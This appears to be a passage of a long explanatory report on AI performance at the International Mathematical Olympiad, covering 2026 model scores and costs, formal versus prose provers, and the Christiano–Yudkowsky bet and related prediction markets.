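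*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from the makers of the coding agent Cline, gives the scores of eight models on the 2026 paper and uses a more explicit marking procedure. Each model received the problem statement and a tool for submitting its answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

| Model | Total | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Price |
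|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | $2.39 |
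| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | $0.23 |
| Median contestant | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly small open-weight model, reached a gold-level score for 12 cents. I would not take the medal literally, but the price is still remarkable. In MathArena's test on the 2025 paper, GPT-5 earned 16 points for $54, although that cost covered dozens of attempts at each problem.

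DeepSeek V4 Flash's gold medal is doubtful for three reasons. Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem, so a total may combine different runs, and the price excludes failed runs. The model fully solved only three problems and got its other nine points from partial credit. Its total is also one point above the gold threshold, so an error as small as the one Nvidia's verifiers made would reduce the medal to silver.

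Results also differed between tests. Kimi K3 scored 42 points in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, even though Cline used the best of several attempts. Magenta's developers included Kimi K3's solutions among the references for their automated judge, which suggests that at least some of the solutions were sound. The difference in scores is most likely due to different settings, different markers, or luck.

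*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the settings can matter. It compares five models on the 2026 exam, using each provider's own coding agent and a scaffold called AutoFyn. A solution earned 7 points only if the argument was complete, and 0 if an essential step lacked a proof. Each solution was audited by a different model from the one that wrote it, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

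With the AutoFyn scaffold, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32, enough for gold, without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points, and Claude Fable 5 could not gain any because it already solved every problem when run in its provider's agent. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with or without AutoFyn.

### What a perfect score leaves out

Once several models score 42, the contest can't show which of them is best. A model that can barely solve Problem 3 and one that could solve much harder problems both get seven points for it. In 2025, the systems from OpenAI and Google tied at 35, but a better system could still have outscored them by solving Problem 6.

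A single perfect score is also weak evidence of reliability. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would get full marks on about 53% of exams (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), while a model with a 99% chance would do so on about 94%. If each takes one exam, there is a good chance that both score 42. Repeated attempts distinguish them better, since the first model would solve all of 24 problems only about 8% of the time. Anthropic's 24 accepted solutions are therefore more informative than its score of 42, even allowing for errors by the judges.

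The strongest models still differ widely in price. In Cline's test, Claude Fable 5 cost about five times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly the same score. The contest is also still useful for comparing smaller models and scaffolds, whose scores range from 16 to the mid-thirties.

For the strongest models, evaluators have moved on to research-level mathematics. Anthropic also reports results on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level problems, and ArXivMath, which draws new questions each month from recent papers. Opus 5 scored about 91% on the June edition of ArXivMath. Models are also nearing the maximum score on FrontierMath, another collection of very hard problems. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on its hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In June, models still had more room to improve on First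 Proof, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Open problems have no maximum score, and OpenAI has published solutions to ten on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. But Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success, so the list doesn't give a success rate.

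## Which approach broke the benchmark

Language models that write proofs in prose were the first to reach the gold threshold, in July 2025, and worked within the students' time limit. The reason for their success is much harder to determine, because OpenAI and Google kept their training methods secret and formal provers solved the same five problems within days. By 2026, general-purpose models could solve the whole exam with or without Lean.

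### The systems compared

The newest system in the table is h1, a simple program that connects a general-purpose model to Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used it to prove all six problems from the 2026 exam, starting from Lean statements by Axiom Math. "Human help" means help with the exam problems themselves.

| System | Problem and proof language | Verifier | Search | Solving time | Olympiad-specific training | Human help | Marker and score |
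|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Lean, geometry language | Lean, geometry engine | tree search, training on variants | up to 3 days | yes, including variants of the exam problems | translated problems | Gowers and Myers, 28 |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | prose | not disclosed | long reasoning, parallel work | 4.5 hours per session | "very little", according to OpenAI | none reported | three hired medallists, 35 |
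| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | prose | not disclosed | parallel reasoning | 4.5 hours per session | corpus of solutions | general hints | IMO coordinators, 35 |
| Seed-Prover, 2025 | Lean, geometry language | Lean, geometry engine | lemmas and revisions | 3 days | formal proofs | translated problems | IMO, 30 (all five solved later) |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Lean, geometry language | Lean, geometry engine | tree search, lemmas | not reported | yes, including its own attempts at the exam | translated problems | Lean and geometry engine, five solved |
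| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold, 2025 | prose | the same model | drafts and bug reports | not reported | none added | two hints at first, later none | the developers, 35 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | prose | trained grader | up to 16 rounds of revision | not reported | competition problems | none reported | company's experts, 35 |
| Celia, 2026 | prose problems, proof language not stated | not fully disclosed | repeated checks, outside tools | within the contest limit | optimised for the contest | prohibited | IMO, 42 |
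| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | not stated | evaluation tools | recursive generation and repair | within the contest limit | separate branch of the model | prohibited | IMO, 42 |
| Nvidia's system, 2026 | prose | trained graders | up to 8 rounds of revision | 4.5 hours | 9,597 proof problems | none reported | IMO, 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | prose | none | one long attempt | not reported | not reported | none | hired experts, 42 |
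| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Lean | Lean | edits and retries | no limit | none added | translated problems | Lean, six solved |

All the systems known to use Lean received their problems from human translators or another company's files. None of them is known to have finished the exam in the time students get.

### First to gold

OpenAI announced its score of 35 points on 19 July 2025, and Google followed on 21 July. Google had held its result back, so the order of the announcements doesn't show whose model finished first. OpenAI's researchers told Sequoia Capital that they entered the problems at about one in the morning, soon after the students had finished. Google's team also received the problems as they came out. The two models probably solved them within a day or so of each other.

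A formal prover solved the same five problems less than a week after natural-language systems did. Seed-Prover completed its fifth problem four days after ByteDance's deadline of 18 July and about three days after OpenAI's announcement. Harmonic published the solutions from its formal prover, Aristotle, on 28 July.

Google has the best claim to the first gold under contest conditions. Its model and OpenAI's both worked from the original wording within the students' time limit, but official markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI chose its own markers. Google's model did, however, have some general hints.

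Nvidia's is the only one of the twelve systems that earned an official gold-level score within the students' time limit and has a published method. It earned that score a year later and with only four complete solutions, but its gold is the best documented of the group.

### General models and more computing time

OpenAI attributes its result to a general language model given more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" beyond continued training of a general base model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Noam Brown contrasted this with CICERO, an AI he and Alexander Wei had worked on that plays the board game Diplomacy. He said such projects took years to produce a system that could do one thing, and that this no longer seemed a good use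 of time because general models were improving so fast.

Moalla and colleagues make a similar argument for Lean. They cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods built around human expertise. Their h1 program has almost no mathematical strategy built into it:

1. The model edits a Lean file. After every edit, Lean returns any errors and the goals that remain. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof.
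2. When the model submits the file, a separate checker compares the proof with the original statement.
3. If the checker rejects it, a language model summarises what has worked and what has failed. The prover then continues from the current file with this summary.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six 2026 Olympiad problems, each in a single run, at an average cost of about $8 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all six in the same loop, for about $54 each. Both models came out before the exam. h1 had no instructions for the model to plan, divide the problem into lemmas, or search a tree, and unlike the formal systems of 2024 and 2025, it had no separate program for geometry.

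AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 formalized research problems with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model with no special training as a prover, solved as many in h1 with an estimated budget of less than 30 cents per problem.

The main objection is that these results come from 2026. In July 2025, the best public model averaged only 13 points in MathArena's test, even with each solution selected from 32 attempts. Sampling more from the general models of the time was clearly not enough, at least with that selection method. OpenAI and Google had something that the public models lacked, and calling their systems "general-purpose" doesn't explain what it was.

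It is also unclear how general these models are. OpenAI collected high-quality mathematical data for training, and later models may have trained on large numbers of proofs. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much exposure to benchmark problems helped, because most leading models are black boxes. A general model that does well may have received the specialised training that used to go into a separate system.

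Human design still matters too, but it now goes into the tools. AxProverBase, another simple loop, makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69 with the same model and budget. About 42% of AxProverBase's compilation failures came from the model importing a library file incorrectly. This can't happen in h1 because the file already imports all of Mathlib.

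### Rewards for proofs that a program can't mark

In the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Wei also wrote that progress on long proofs required "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards" (RL is reinforcement learning). On this view, more computing time would not have been enough by itself, and OpenAI needed a new way to train a model on work that no program can mark.

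The project's history gives some support for this. Brown recalled that Wei had pitched a new technique to colleagues, who were fairly sceptical until it began to improve results on hard-to-verify tasks. The ideas had started to come together only about six months before the interview. Outsiders reached a similar conclusion from the proofs. In an online discussion that Myers started among Lean users, Justin Asher wrote that the model seemed much better at checking its own work than earlier models, which suggested a better algorithm or more frequent feedback during training.

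DeepSeekMath-V2 and the small model SU-01 later showed openly that rewarding whole proofs can work. However, Huang and Yang's scaffold solved the same five problems, by their own marking, without new training.

Rewarding whole proofs added less than one percentage point to SU-01's score on the easier half of Google's proof problems. Four of the five problems that the gold-level models solved in 2025 were easy or moderate by Olympiad standards. If OpenAI's model learned in a similar way, proof rewards may have contributed less to its 35 points than Wei's account implies, but the model may have started from a different point.

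### One core with different verifiers

The contrast between formal and informal systems may be misleading. Before the 2025 contest, a writer on Lemmata, a blog about AI and mathematics, wondered whether AlphaProof and the reasoning models of the time were "essentially similar", since both seemed able to grind out straightforward solutions but not to find creative ones.

The methods have a lot in common. AlphaProof and DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, both learn from a verifier's assessments of their own proofs, and both use a great deal of computation on a hard problem. AlphaProof generates millions of variants of such a problem and learns from them, according to the abstract of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. The largest difference is that Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs, while a trained model grades DeepSeekMath-V2's.

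OpenAI's researchers did not see their result as a defeat for Lean. When an interviewer suggested that informal verification could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown replied, "I would not say that's the right takeaway." Wei called the two approaches "orthogonal". OpenAI had chosen prose because informal reasoning can handle much more of the world than a formal language can express. The 2025 results fit the researchers' view of Lean, since the best prose and Lean systems solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth.

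Reinforcement learning, verification and heavy computation are too common a combination to explain why some systems succeed and others don't. AlphaGo also combined them, as did AlphaProof, which failed on two problems in 2024.

The verifier also affects how long a system can safely search. AlphaProof could search for days without accepting a proof with a gap, whereas a system with a trained grader is more likely to accept a wrong proof the longer it searches. But a grader that reads prose doesn't need the problem translated into a formal language.

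### Taking a formal prover apart

Google DeepMind later ran an experiment that separates some of these ingredients. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for building agents that write Lean proofs. They built four versions:

- The basic agent runs copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that work independently. Each edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If it runs out of turns, it leaves notes for its next attempt.
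- The second version can also ask AlphaProof to prove individual steps.
- The third has no AlphaProof, but its copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model compares these drafts, and the search usually builds on the more promising ones.
- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

The full agent attempted 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and solved nine. One of the nine, Problem 125, concerns sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...) and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the integers up to N for every large N. The agent proved that they don't, since the share gets as close to zero as you like for suitable values of N.

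Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the same nine problems to the simpler agents, and the basic agent solved all of them. The main paper compares costs for six of the problems. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the simpler agents on two of these, including Problem 125, and about twice as much on the other four.

The basic agent could solve all nine problems without the elaborate search when it used the main language model, but it solved none with smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof by itself also solved none. Tsoukalas and colleagues were surprised by the basic agent's success because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the project. They credit the change to better language models and to the feedback from Lean.

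The full agent had already solved the nine problems, so they were not a neutral sample. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the other 344 the basic agent would have solved. The full agent might have a larger advantage on problems that neither has solved yet.

Moalla and colleagues also gave h1 more time on each attempt, using the same Gemini model on five of the Erdős problems. A single long attempt succeeded about 82% of the time and cost an average of $121 per success, while the full agent succeeded 76% of the time and cost $317 per success. However, h1 failed all 16 attempts at Problem 125, each time because Lean took too long to check the proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, also uses a simple loop, with little more than a command line and a text editor.

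These experiments are strong evidence that the underlying language model mattered most by 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2025, when models were much less capable and small improvements in checking could make a large difference. Most likely, the first gold scores came when general models had become nearly good enough and OpenAI and Google each found a way to make them reliable. It is still unknown whether they did this mainly through training or through search during the exam.

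### What the secrecy hides

A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the new proof rewards, then give both versions the same computing time on the exam. Another would be to keep the training fixed and vary the number of parallel attempts. OpenAI and Google could have run both tests, but they published results from neither, and outsiders don't have the models needed to run them.

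DeepSeek's method is enough to get a similar score, but OpenAI may not have used it. The claim of "very little" Olympiad-specific work is also hard to interpret without knowing what was in the general training data, because a few thousand well-chosen proofs might be a tiny part of the training and still matter a lot.

Google's Deep Think was trained partly on data from AlphaProof, so its natural-language gold may be due in part to a formal checker. It is not clear whether the version that reached the same score without the Olympiad material was also trained without AlphaProof's data.

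Google DeepMind described AlphaProof in detail in a paper that Nature Asia dates to November 2025, sixteen months after the 2024 contest. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI gave a comparable account of how it trained its 2025 model.

### General models that write Lean

Being able to consult Lean at every step stopped being much of an advantage for specialised provers once general models learned to use tools. In h1 and the basic AlphaProof Nexus agent, an ordinary language model gets Lean's feedback throughout its work. The Lemmata post had suggested that this advantage might keep specialised provers ahead, because a general model would probably have to write a whole proof before checking and revising it.

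After the 2025 Olympiad, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argued that it was a mistake to treat a neural network as the assistant of an exact symbolic solver, according to The Decoder's *AI math olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*. He saw formal languages such as Lean as "tools we learn how to use", for neural networks as well as for people.

OpenAI declined the formal version of the 2025 Olympiad, but it now uses Lean for important results. In September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and fully formalized the result in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes. Moalla and colleagues report that the work involved about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. The switch to Lean makes sense because three medallists can mark an Olympiad proof in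 a few hours, but nobody can review that much research mathematics so quickly.

Anthropic's work on prime numbers shows the same shift within a few months. In August 2026, Claude wrote a prose paper about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of primes. According to Anthropic, two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

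The order was different in November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where those zeros lie. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers.

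This is good evidence that the two approaches have merged. A general language model helped find a proof that uses ideas from many areas of mathematics, and a formal checker verified it. It is much weaker evidence that such a system needs little human guidance, because Alpöge chose the initial strategy and steered the early work. It also doesn't show that Claude needed Lean to find the argument, as opposed to checking it.

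The mathematician Michael Rubinstein made one of the independent checks. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why the Lean theorems express the intended conjectures, something a proof checker cannot establish. Rubinstein then compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through two separately written kernels, with no errors. A prose account is taking longer: by 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

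## Bets and forecasts on an Olympiad gold

In 2021, few forecasters expected an AI to win an Olympiad gold medal within four years. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the risks of AI, both thought it was unlikely but disagreed about how unlikely. In early 2022 they publicly bet their credibility, not money, on the outcome. Others traded on prediction markets, entered a forecasting tournament, or bet $500 of their own money.

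### A dispute about sudden and gradual progress

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed at the 2008 Olympiad, expected AI to improve quickly but fairly smoothly, so that trends and growing investment would give some warning. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected sudden jumps that would be hard to predict. They debated this in late 2021 and looked for a prediction that would soon prove one of them wrong.

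A suitable bet was surprisingly hard to find. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the end of the world. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth before 2045, but the bet could take decades to settle, and Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world ended first.

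Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if theorem-proving records were broken in 2023 and the IMO Grand Challenge was met in 2024. When someone pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%.

Christiano's first reaction was that 2025 was out of the question, and he gave gold a 4% chance. He then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem prover taking each one. Gold looked possible on two, tough but possible on four, and unlikely on four. He raised his estimate to 8% without any new AI results, because he had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold.

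In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Some readers thought both numbers were too low. One believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another estimated 30%, on the intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Christiano said he was somewhat uneasy about this and would have preferred a bet in which his own probability was closer to 50% and Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

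### One bit against an eighth of a bit

The scoring compares the probabilities that the two men gave to whatever happened. Suppose a reader trusts them equally at the start. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's grows by a factor of

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

If no AI wins gold, Christiano's relative weight grows by a factor of

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095.

A bit is a factor of two in the odds, so a gold gives Yudkowsky log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and no gold gives Christiano log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits. A reader who started evenly split between them would move to 67 to 33 in Yudkowsky's favour after a gold, or 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour without one.

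A money bet gives the same ratios. Suppose each man has 1,000 units and they trade at 12%, halfway between their estimates. Each follows the Kelly rule, staking the amount that maximises the long-run growth of his wealth according to his own probabilities. Once the outcome is known, his wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave that outcome and divided by the market's probability for it.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio |
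|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1,000 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 1,333 | 1,000 × 0.08 / 0.12 = 667 | 2 to 1 |
| No gold | 1,000 × 0.84 / 0.88 = 955 | 1,000 × 0.92 / 0.88 = 1,045 | 1 to 1.095 |

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought a gold unlikely. By his own probabilities, each expected to gain on average, 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits for Yudkowsky and 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits for Christiano. These gains are tiny, since it would take ten one-bit wins to move a reader from even odds to about 1,000 to 1.

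Even a one-bit update, which doubles the weight given to Yudkowsky, may be too large a response to a gold. A commenter suggested multiplying his weight by about 1.05 instead, because neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his claim about doubling into a footnote. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, whereas readers want to know whose general picture of AI is right.

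Christiano also encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability in advance if he had one, since he would then get more credit if an AI won gold. At 32%, for example, he would have gained two bits from a gold. Yudkowsky didn't change his number, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16% from then on.

### What would count as a gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky made slightly different predictions. Christiano's was about an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky thought the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open source might hide a real achievement, so he referred instead to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Under that wording, a model released in December 2025 might count even if it was trained after the solutions were public.

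Christiano settled most of the details before the 2025 contest, in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about the bet on the play-money site Manifold. He said that he would concede under these conditions:

- The AI may write formal proofs or prose, but must end up with a single proof of each problem. It can generate many candidates and choose its favourite.
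- It gets no partial credit, so it needs enough complete solutions to reach the gold threshold.
- It has 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If the developers won't say how long it ran, and the method seems to benefit from a very large amount of computation, Christiano would assume that it took longer.
- The developers may mark the proofs themselves, as long as their conclusion looks defensible.
- They must choose the software, its parameters and the computer cluster before seeing the problems. They can't run a hundred systems and report whichever one wins gold.

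Outsiders can't easily check the last condition, so he would give developers the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest. He would have put the probability slightly higher, at 10%, if attempts on the 2025 paper were allowed until the end of the year, and much higher if any past paper could be attempted at any time.

Traders had argued about these points for months. In comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one argued that the bet would be settled, at least in spirit, if OpenAI's o3 earned gold on the 2024 paper without having seen it. Another replied that o3 was built after that contest. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad. Yudkowsky said less about his own criteria, but expected that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had been settled.

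The detailed terms caused little trouble. OpenAI and Google each reported five complete solutions within the students' time limit, worth 35 points, exactly the threshold. OpenAI announced its score three days after the second exam and Google five days after, and the rules allowed OpenAI to hire its own markers. Nobody outside the companies could rule out that they had tried several systems, but Christiano's benefit of the doubt applied here. He confirmed the result, and the Manifold market, which needed an acknowledgement from only one of the two men, resolved to "yes".

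None of the formal provers would have won the bet for Yudkowsky. Google DeepMind's two systems missed the gold threshold by a point in 2024 and took up to three days on a problem. Seed-Prover needed days for three of the problems it solved in 2025. Harmonic did not report how long Aristotle ran, and under Christiano's rule that omission would have counted against the system.

The 2025 result was close to the reverse of what Christiano had worried about. He wrote that his main concern in 2022 had been that a more traditional theorem prover, such as OpenAI's early system GPT-f, might get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. In 2025 the gold threshold was 35, and the systems that reached it were language models writing prose, though they failed on the one hard combinatorics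 problem.

### The "hardest problem" forecast

Christiano's second forecast fared better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four Olympiads, under the same conditions. To avoid arguments, he set a rule in advance for which problem counts as the hardest. It is Problem 3 if Problem 6 is geometry, or if Problem 3 is combinatorics and Problem 6 is algebra. Otherwise, it is Problem 6.

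In 2024, Problem 3 was a combinatorics problem about a sequence that counts its own terms and Problem 6 was an algebra problem about functions, so the rule picks Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. In 2025, the rule picks Problem 6, a combinatorics problem about tiling a grid, on which neither OpenAI nor Google scored a point. The event that Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen.

In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which was the hardest problem by the students' results. Only five students solved it, while eight solved Problem 3. Christiano had said that he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the problems, which could have made 2024 a difficult case for him. His forecast might still have been correct because of the time limit.

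His rule favours combinatorics because some problems that are hard for students are easy for a machine. One commenter gave the example of Problem 3 from 2005, an inequality that a computer can prove in one line by writing an expression as a sum of squares. Christiano accepted the point and roughly estimated that each contest had perhaps a 2–3% chance of putting an inequality like this in the hardest position, or about 10% over four contests. If a serious effort had a 50% chance of solving it, this route alone contributed 5%, which was more than his total of 4%, but he left the total unchanged.

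Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so his forecast on it can't be scored against Christiano's. Christiano's success is weak evidence by itself, because someone who had given the event a 20% chance would have scored only about a quarter of a bit worse than he did (log₂(0.96/0.80) ≈ 0.26).

### Why the mix of problems mattered

Another commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that Christiano had put his two probabilities much too close together. This commenter had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest often considered harder than the IMO. The argument went roughly like this:

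1. Computers could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry by turning it into algebra. Some papers have two geometry problems, worth 14 points.
2. An easy combinatorics problem had a better than 50% chance of being within reach by 2024.
3. The AI then needs only one medium problem in algebra or number theory to reach 28 points. Some types, such as equations in whole numbers, suit a specialised program.

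In a year with favorable problems, an AI could therefore win gold without any of the ability needed for the hardest one. The commenter's example was 2015, when the five easiest problems were two in geometry that a machine could solve by brute force, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation. A dedicated AI might have scored 35 that year with no chance of solving Problem 6, which was combinatorics.

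The commenter's forecast described well what happened ten years later, when both companies solved the five easier problems and failed on the combinatorics problem at the end. However, the commenter was thinking of specialised solvers, and the systems that achieved this were language models without tools.

The 2024 paper was much less favourable, with only one geometry problem and two combinatorics problems, and the medium-difficulty combinatorics problem was unusually hard. If the two papers had come in the opposite order, AlphaProof might have won gold in 2024 (given enough time), and the language models of 2025 might have missed it. Nobody forecasting in 2022 could have known which years would have favourable papers. Christiano expected AI systems to get several attempts, one of which was fairly likely to be on an easy paper.

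Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made the same objection shortly before the 2025 contest, calling medals "a fickle metric". Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, if Google released a result, but only a 5% chance of impressing people with its creativity. Almost all of the 70% came from scenarios in which the exam contained few hard combinatorics problems. Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems.

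Burnham was right about the paper, but he expected Google to use AlphaProof. It used Gemini instead, so the 70% forecast was never tested. The language models solved five problems.

### The Manifold market

A play-money market on the bet opened in 2022, and its price shows how traders' views changed.

| Date | Price of "yes" | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | one trader bet the price down |
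| July 2024 | about 69% | Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score |
| early 2025 | about 85% | OpenAI had released new reasoning models |
| July 2025, before the result | 40–45% | no gold-level system was public |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced 35 points |

At first the market's probability was far higher than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. The early price is probably weak evidence of foresight, even though it looks prescient now. The trader who moved it from 58% to 40% thought the bet was a bargain but noted that it would lock up money for years. Traders have better uses for their funds than correcting a price they expect to stay wrong for a long time, so the error can persist. Manifold's staff discussed remedies such as small interest-free loans. The price must have dropped much further at some point, because one user later recalled buying at about 20%.

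The biggest rises came in July 2024. A rise of 20 percentage points coincided with an article that broke the embargo on DeepMind's silver and was then retracted. Another rise, of 30 points, coincided with the official announcement.

The fall in 2025 is harder to explain, because the price roughly halved in the months before an AI succeeded. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* still stood at 82% in the spring. One sceptical trader there wrote that the AI systems couldn't do combinatorics, and that AlphaProof had taken days and had arguably been lucky with Problem 6. Others cited that spring's US olympiad, on which most public language models scored under 5%. Time was also passing without news of a better system.

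Some of the doubt was about the judges, Christiano and Yudkowsky. A trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* expected that by December 2025 models would have read the solutions online, that a company would claim to have filtered them out of its training data, and that one of the judges might believe it. The trader also complained that the market was biased towards "yes" because only one judge had to agree.

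Worries like these don't explain the whole fall, because the price also fell in a similar market that had explicit rules and did not depend on the two men. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required the students' time limits and a report within a month of the contest, and its price fell from 77% in the spring to 52% before the result.

The traders were probably reasoning sensibly from the public evidence, since the best public model averaged only 13 points on the 2025 exam. The research behind OpenAI's result was so recent that, according to Noam Brown, it surprised many people inside the company. Almost nobody knew about it, so the market price couldn't reflect it. People who traded on the public evidence did worse than people who bought in January and held.

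### Metaculus and the real-money markets

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asks for a date instead of a yes or no. A series of median forecasts quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, which seems to come from this question, moved as follows:

| Forecast made in | Median date for gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
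| July 2024 | 2026 |

The median forecast moved 14 years earlier in the first year alone. During that year OpenAI built a prover that solved two IMO problems, along with many from easier American contests. A shift this large suggests that forecasters in 2021 had hardly any past results to extrapolate from, so a modest piece of news was enough to change their estimates substantially.

The Metaculus question on an Olympiad gold requires an open-source AI, so the gold-level scores of July 2025 did not settle it. At one point before those results, the median forecast was July 2026, with half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. After the results, the estimate was 15 August 2026.

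The same kind of condition affected real-money bets. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* ran until the end of 2025 and named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, which funds the AIMO Prize, as the sources for the outcome. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market on the betting site Polymarket with about $1 million in trades, also relied on the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize both require openness, and neither OpenAI's nor Google's model was open. In late trades on Polymarket, "yes" sold for 0.1 cents on the dollar.

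A forecaster could therefore correctly predict what AI would do in 2025 and still lose money because of the open-source condition. Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2021 and excluded that condition from his prediction.

### Five hundred dollars on search

In early 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, $500 at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. Taking even odds implies that the user thought gold more likely than not, a much bolder forecast than Yudkowsky's. The terms were roughly Metaculus's, except that the AI could be closed-source. Zvi Mowshowitz, who later wrote *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, agreed to rule on any dispute. Based on the July 2025 scores, the user appears to have won.

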